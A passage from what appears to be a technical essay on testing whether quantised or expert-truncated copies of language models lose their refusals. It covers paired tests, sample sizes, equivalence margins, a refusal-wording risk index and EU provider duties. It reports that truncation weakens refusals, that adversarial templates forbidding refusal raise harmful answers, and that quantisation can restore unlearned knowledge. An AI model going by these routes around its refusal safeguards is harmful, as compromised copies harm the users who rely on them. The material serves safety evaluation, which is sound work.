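| Q-realign | 1,000 requests for the classifiers, 200 for quantisation | 1.4 GPU hours | pushes them further from harmless ones |

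Q-resafe comes closest to restoring the full model's behavior because it uses the full model's own answers as its target. If the full model answers a harmless question about knives, Q-resafe should not teach the copy to refuse it. Q-realign does not use the full model's answers as a target for requests labelled harmful, and its 50 harmless examples may not include harmless questions that sound dangerous, so the copy could learn to refuse those too.

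The main results of the four papers don't show whether compressed copies refuse too many harmless requests, because none includes XSTest or a similar test. They cover general abilities instead, measured through conversation for Q-resafe and critical weight protection, and mostly through multiple-choice tests for the other two. A copy could refuse many reasonable questions about medicines or weapons without scoring much lower on any of these measures.

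All four papers tested only dense models with at most 13 billion parameters, so their tests couldn't reveal the problems of applying these methods to a large MoE model. Both scoring methods need gradients for every weight. A home user couldn't compute these for a model with 397 billion parameters, so whoever makes the compressed file would have to do it. Rarely used experts would also get unreliable scores. If 128 harmful requests contain 40 tokens each, an average expert in Qwen3.5 would process only about 100 of those 5,120 tokens, and some would process none. Q-realign shifts the vectors for harmful requests, and in an MoE model that could change which experts the later routers select.

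### Safety training that allows for compression

Quantisation-aware training, which OpenAI used for gpt-oss, can avoid some of these problems if the model learns to refuse during it, because refusal then can't depend on changes that rounding would erase. But the training still has to include safety data. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat given quantisation-aware training on harmless conversations complied with 16.9% of harmful requests.

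For MoE models, safety training could also take routing into account. If the program varied which experts ran while the model learned to refuse, its refusals might depend less on any particular expert and so might survive pruning, truncation or a changed routing choice. Unlike SafeStart, this training would make the weights themselves more robust. The idea is plausible, but the four papers here contain no evidence for it, since none of their models has a router.

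## Testing the copy that will run

How much a given kind of compression weakens refusal depends on the model, so nobody can look it up. Potraghloo and colleagues found that the effects of truncation varied across their nine models far more than chance alone would explain. Finding out how a particular copy behaves requires a transfer test, in which the tester gives the full model and the copy the same requests and counts the answers that change.

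### Recording the setup

A safety result applies to a file and its settings together, so the tester should write down everything that affects the answers:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact file, by hash or revision number | Publishers replace files without changing their names |
| The program that runs it, with its version | Programs differ in their arithmetic and in how they format prompts |
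| Experts per token | One line of configuration changes this |
| Precision of the KV cache | This is a setting of the program, not part of the file |
| Chat template and system prompt | They add text that the user doesn't see |
| Sampling settings and maximum answer length | They affect which answers appear and where they stop |

If the program replaces experts that are missing from the cache, the size of the cache belongs on the list too.

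The model's name isn't enough to identify the file. Potraghloo and colleagues used two releases of OLMoE in two rounds of experiments, and only the release number tells them apart.

The chat template, the text a program wraps around each message, is easy to overlook. The templates for Qwen1.5-MoE and Moonlight add a default system message when the user hasn't written one. The GPT-OSS template adds a line with the reasoning level and the date, so a test run on another day may use slightly different prompts.

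A tester can easily end up with a different model from the one they asked for, so it is also worth checking that the program has applied the settings. The bitsandbytes library, for example, left experts unquantised without an error message. Potraghloo's team had every run confirm the number of experts in the loaded configuration.

### Running both versions

The test itself has seven steps:

1. Choose the requests, the templates and the main comparison before generating any answers.
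2. Run the full model on all the requests.
3. Run it again with the requests in a different order, to measure the noise.
4. Run the copy on the same requests, with the settings it will have in use.
5. Check the copy's answers for endless repetition and missing endings.
6. Give both versions harmless requests that sound dangerous.
7. Have a judge label all the answers, and have people check some of the labels without knowing which version wrote them.

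The second step is the hardest for someone with a small machine. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B takes up 794 GB at 16 bits, so the tester would have to rent a server. A hosted version is easier to use, but the host may add filters or a system prompt, or may run a compressed copy. When no 16-bit baseline was available, Kadadekar compared each copy with the most precise version available. This is a reasonable substitute, but it can't detect damage that both versions share.

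If the full model and the compressed copy run in different programs, the test measures the combined effect of the compression and the program, which is what a user needs to know. Finding the cause of a difference would require running both in the same program.

How long testing takes depends mostly on the machine. Potraghloo and colleagues generated about 7,000 answers from a small MoE model in 12 to 24 minutes on one workstation GPU, and judging them took about as long. Flash-moe reaches 4.36 tokens per second, so generating 700 answers of 512 tokens each would take about 23 hours.

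For the coherence check, a program can flag an answer if more than half of its three-word sequences are repeats. At the recommended two-thirds setting, none of the answers that truncation turned harmful on Qwen1.5-MoE failed this check, so gibberish didn't cause the rise in harmful answers there. Missing answers need a separate check, because a harmful or safe label means little when there is no final answer. With two experts per token instead of four, GPT-OSS-20B gave no final answer to 162 of 1,416 requests, compared with 3 for the original.

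Testing a copy on harmless requests shows whether it refuses more of everything, but it can't replace testing on harmful ones. After truncation, Qwen1.5-MoE refused 18.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts, down from 24.0%. Judged by this figure alone, the model would seem to have improved.

People can limit their checking to the answers where a mistake by the automated judge would affect the result. Potraghloo's team had annotators read both versions' answers wherever the judge's label had changed. Some kinds of test need more human checking than others. In Kadadekar's study, two automated judges agreed on 98.0% of the bias questions and 91.1% of the plain harmful requests, but on only 73.8% of the truthfulness questions.

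### The paired test

Because both versions answer the same requests, the tester can compare them request by request. Potraghloo and colleagues report that truncation turned 101 of Qwen1.5-MoE's answers harmful under the template that forbids refusing. The net rise was 18.4 points, or 87 of 472 requests, so about 14 answers must have turned safe. Together with the original rate of 220 harmful answers, this gives the full table:

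| | Truncated model: harmful | Truncated model: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Original model: harmful | 206 | 14 |
| Original model: safe | 101 | 151 |

McNemar's test uses only the 115 answers that changed. If truncation had no effect on the overall rate, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 101 to 14 would be less than one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵). Chance therefore can't plausibly explain the result. The approximate 95% interval for the rise is 14 to 23 points.

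On plain requests, truncation changed 28 labels, while a rerun of the original model changed only 9. McNemar's test detects no net change because equal numbers of answers changed in each direction, but truncation did change how the model treated individual requests. A tester should therefore report the number of changes in each direction as well as the net change, and compare the total with that of a rerun.

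The test assumes the requests are independent. Ten rewordings of one request will probably flip together, so they don't count as ten pieces of evidence. Potraghloo's team left out near-duplicates when they assembled their 889 new requests.

Running many comparisons also produces false alarms, since at a 5% level about one in twenty comparisons with no real difference will look significant by chance. For their 21 main comparisons, Potraghloo's team used Holm's correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/21, the next below 0.05/20, and so on, stopping at the first one that fails. Choosing one main comparison in advance avoids the problem, as long as the tester doesn't switch to a more striking one afterwards.

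### How many requests to use

The number of requests needed depends on the smallest rise that the tester wants to detect, d, and on the share of answers that change in either direction, f. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the rise (the test's power), an approximate formula is

n ≈ (1.96 · √f + 0.84 · √(f − d²))² / d²

Suppose 8% of the answers change, with 5.5% turning harmful and 2.5% turning safe. The net rise is then 3 points, and the formula gives about 700 requests. Other cases need very different numbers:

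| Answers that change | To detect a 1-point rise | 3-point rise | 5-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3,100 | 350 | not possible |
| 8% | 6,300 | 700 | 250 |
| 16% | 12,600 | 1,400 | 500 |

(A 5-point rise is impossible if only 4% of the answers change.)

Noise alone can use up much of this allowance. Rerunning the unmodified models changed up to 12.5% of the labels, so assuming 8% isn't pessimistic.

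With 100 requests, a tester would have less than a one-in-five chance of detecting the 3-point rise in the 8% example. With the 472 requests that Potraghloo and colleagues used, the chance would still be only about 63%. That many requests was enough to detect the large effects they found, but they could have missed a small effect on one of the other models.

Testing the full model and the copy on the same requests saves a lot of work. If they answered different requests, detecting a rise from 10% to 13% would take about 1,800 requests for each version.

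### Showing that a copy is no worse

A test that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. Suppose a tester gives the same 100 requests to the full model and a compressed copy, and 5 answers change from safe to harmful while 2 change from harmful to safe. The difference is not significant (p = 0.45), but the 90% interval for the change in the rate of harmful answers runs from about −1 to +7 percentage points, so the copy could be considerably less safe.

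Suppose another copy answers 1,000 requests, and 42 answers change from safe to harmful while 38 change from harmful to safe. This result isn't significant either, but the interval runs only from about −1 to +2 points, which rules out a large change. The first test couldn't rule one out, yet both results would appear as "no significant difference" in a summary.

To show that a copy is close enough to the full model, the tester has to decide in advance how large a change is acceptable. With a margin of 3 points, the two versions count as equivalent if the 90% interval lies between −3 and +3. The interval is 90%, not 95%, because the method combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level. If only a rise in harmful answers matters, only the upper end has to be below +3, and statisticians call the copy non-inferior. When 8% of the answers change and the true net change is zero, showing non-inferiority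 at 80% power takes about 550 requests, and showing equivalence about 760.

A copy can also differ detectably from the full model and still pass. Potraghloo and colleagues applied SafeStart, their remedy of running all the experts at the start, to the three models that truncation had damaged. With the three models pooled, the second judge's scores showed a rise of 1.5 points, with a 90% interval of 0.2 to 2.8 points. There is probably a small rise, but it lies within the margin.

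Choosing a margin means judging how much harm is acceptable, and 3 points won't suit every model. That margin is about as large as the noise that Potraghloo's team measured. Reruns moved the rate by up to 2.75 points on the seven main models with the first judge, but by up to 3.4 points with the second judge and 3.6 points on DeepSeek-MoE-16B. The team also set the margin only after running the first two models. With the template that dictates the opening, GPT-OSS-20B gave a harmful answer to one of the 472 requests. Under a 3-point margin, that number could rise to about 15, which few people would describe as no worse. A smaller margin makes more sense for a model that refuses almost everything, but the test then needs more requests.

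Kadadekar treats small differences as practical tolerances and says the study ran no formal equivalence tests. This limits what we can conclude from the finding that refusal rates stayed within 2.7 points at Q5_K_M. If each copy answered 220 harmful requests, as the rates suggest, and only 4% of the answers changed, the 90% interval would extend about 2.2 points either side of the measured change. An observed loss of 2.7 points could therefore reflect a true loss of almost 5 points.

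### Screening copies by how they refuse

Somebody with dozens of copies may want to decide which to test first. Kadadekar proposes the Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI), which measures whether a copy words its refusals differently from the original. It uses four features:

- the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening
- the number of different openings, relative to the number of refusals
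- the entropy of the openings, which is higher when the model uses many of them about equally often
- the average length of a refusal in tokens

For each feature, the program takes the size of the change from the original and scales it to between 0 and 1, using the smallest and largest changes among the study's 45 compressed copies. The index is a weighted sum:

RTSI = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

where each φ is a scaled change. A feature gets a larger weight w if it correlated more strongly with lost refusals in the study. Scores below 0.10 count as low risk, scores from 0.10 to 0.40 as moderate, and anything higher as high.

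The GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, which lost more refusals than any other, scored 0.43. Its refusals used the most common opening 33.5 percentage points less often than the original's and were 68 tokens longer on average. Other dangerous copies also tended to lose their standard opening and write longer, more varied refusals.

The index flagged all ten copies that had lost refusals while keeping their quality, and put 23 of the 45 in the low-risk group. But Kadadekar chose the features and cut-offs using the same copies. As a partial check, Kadadekar left out one copy at a time, recalculated the weights and scaling from the other 44, and scored the missing one. The index still flagged all ten, but the features and cut-offs stayed the same, so this didn't test the index on new copies. Even without this problem, ten out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%.

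The best single feature, the rate of different openings, identified nine of the ten dangerous copies, and all four features together did only slightly better. The change in the raw refusal rate identified eight. That is odd, because a large fall in refusals is part of the definition of a dangerous copy. Perhaps the two refusal rates came from different prompts or were counted differently.

RTSI also saves little work compared with a direct test. The tester still has to collect the copy's answers to harmful requests before measuring how it words its refusals. That is most of the work of a direct test, which then only requires judging the answers.

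The index can't certify safety, because a copy that never refuses can score as low-risk. Kadadekar tried the program on published answers from Llama 2 and Vicuna to the same 100 jailbreak prompts. Llama 2 refused 79 of them, always with the same opening, and Vicuna refused none. With no refusals to measure, the program gave Vicuna a score of 0, which falls in the low-risk group. Kadadekar treats this case as insufficient data, but someone who looked only at the score could approve a model that refused nothing.

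The weights, scaling and cut-offs come from quantised dense models of at most 7 billion parameters. Kadadekar recommends recalibrating the weights and scaling for models above 13 billion parameters, judges from a different family, conversations of several turns, or languages other than English. Large MoE models exceed that size, and a model that reasons before it answers may need different features. Recalibration requires several copies with known refusal rates, so it only makes sense for a publisher who makes many copies, and a user with one copy should test it directly.

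### Which results carry over

A developer's finding that a model can't do something dangerous usually also holds for a compressed copy. If the full model can't guide someone through work with a pathogen, a copy that is worse at everything shouldn't be able to either. The full model's score is then an upper limit on the copy's.

This only works if the developer measured everything the model could do, including what it would normally refuse to do. Suppose a model can correctly answer 60% of the questions in a dangerous-capability test but refuses half of those, so it scores 30%. A compressed copy that can answer a tenth fewer questions but never refuses would score 54%. Developers can avoid this problem by testing a version that doesn't refuse.

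The ceiling can also fail if compression restores lost knowledge or capabilities. Quantisation seems to restore unlearned knowledge, and retraining after pruning can have a similar effect. In these cases, the copy needs its own dangerous-capability test.

Good scores don't carry over in the same way, because the compressed copy can score lower than the full model. For example, the copy may not use tools reliably, even if the full model does.

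Refusal, bias, truthfulness and deception have no such ceiling, because they depend on what the model tends to do, and the experiments show that compression can shift these tendencies in either direction. Qwen1.5-MoE, for example, answered more harmful requests after truncation and fewer after 4-bit quantisation. Only a direct test can reliably show which way a copy's behaviour has shifted.

Some safety tests are run on a company's service. If the service uses filters to block dangerous requests and answers, the results reflect the filters as well as the model. Someone who downloads the weights doesn't get the filters, so the results don't apply to a local copy, even an exact one.

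If a user adds a local filter, such as Llama Guard 3, the tester should test the model and filter together, with a judge other than the filter. If Llama Guard 3 were also the judge, it would flag almost none of the remaining answers, because it would already have blocked those it classifies as harmful.

### If anyone can remove the refusals

One could object that this testing is pointless for open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Losing a few refusals to compression would make no difference to a determined attacker.

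I think this is right about attackers. Potraghloo and colleagues also expect their findings to help attackers very little, because the templates are public and only the person running the model can change its number of experts. For someone who plans to misuse a model, its capabilities matter more than how often it refuses.

But most people who run a compressed copy want the model to fit on their machine, not to remove its refusals. Potraghloo's team studied a situation in which an operator turns on a faster setting after checking only accuracy, and the users don't know about it. A family that shares such a model at home, or a small company that uses it for customer chat, would expect roughly the behaviour that the developer described and wouldn't have chosen to give it up.

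The objection also applies only to misuse. A copy that gives more stereotyped answers or handles medical emergencies worse harms users who ask ordinary questions, with no attacker involved. That harm is no smaller because somebody else could have made the model worse on purpose.

### Who is expected to retest

Developers' tests vary in what they cover. OpenAI evaluated gpt-oss with its experts at 4 bits, so the results apply to the small file that most people download, but not to copies that others have compressed further. Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5 gives no refusal results even for the full model. Among those who publish compressed copies, NVIDIA points out that it didn't develop the model, and antirez describes how well his 2-bit copy works for his own programming. These cases are too few to show what publishers do in general, but they are enough to show that a user can't assume somebody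 has tested a particular file's refusals.

In the European Union, the law places most duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who counts as a provider. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, somebody who modifies a model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Even then, they only have to document the modification, such as the changes and any new training data.

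Compression uses far less computation than this threshold. The guidelines generally count a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, so the threshold for the smallest such model is a third of that, about 3 × 10²². Making the 2.75-bit MoESQ copy of Qwen3.5 took 19 hours on eight B200 GPUs. Even at full speed, the GPUs would have performed only a little over 10²¹ operations in that time, less than a twentieth of the threshold, and truncation uses no training computation.

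The threshold measures the effort behind a change rather than its effect on behaviour. The two may be loosely related for fine-tuning, but truncating Qwen1.5-MoE took only one line of configuration and weakened its refusals. The Commission set the threshold high so that people could build on existing models without taking on a large company's paperwork. A hobbyist who shares a quantised file could hardly meet a provider's obligations. As a result, anyone who only compresses a model is unlikely to have a provider's duty to test it.

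The original developer has more duties if its model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. It must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, and assess risks that arise from its use. Releasing the weights openly doesn't remove these duties. The Commission treats the developer's own later versions as the same model, so these duties should also cover an official 4-bit release. Whether the developer has to consider copies made by others is less clear. Arguably it does, because a developer that releases a 400-billion-parameter model can foresee that people will compress it.

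The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million. The guidelines aren't legally binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

Publishers of compressed copies are in the best position to test them, whatever the law requires. They often have the hardware to run the full model, and one test can serve everyone who downloads the file. A useful report would give the file's hash, the settings used, and the number of answers that changed in each direction. It couldn't cover every setting users choose later, so someone who lowers the number of experts or quantises the KV cache would still have to test that change. They would only need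 to run the copy, using the published answers as a baseline.
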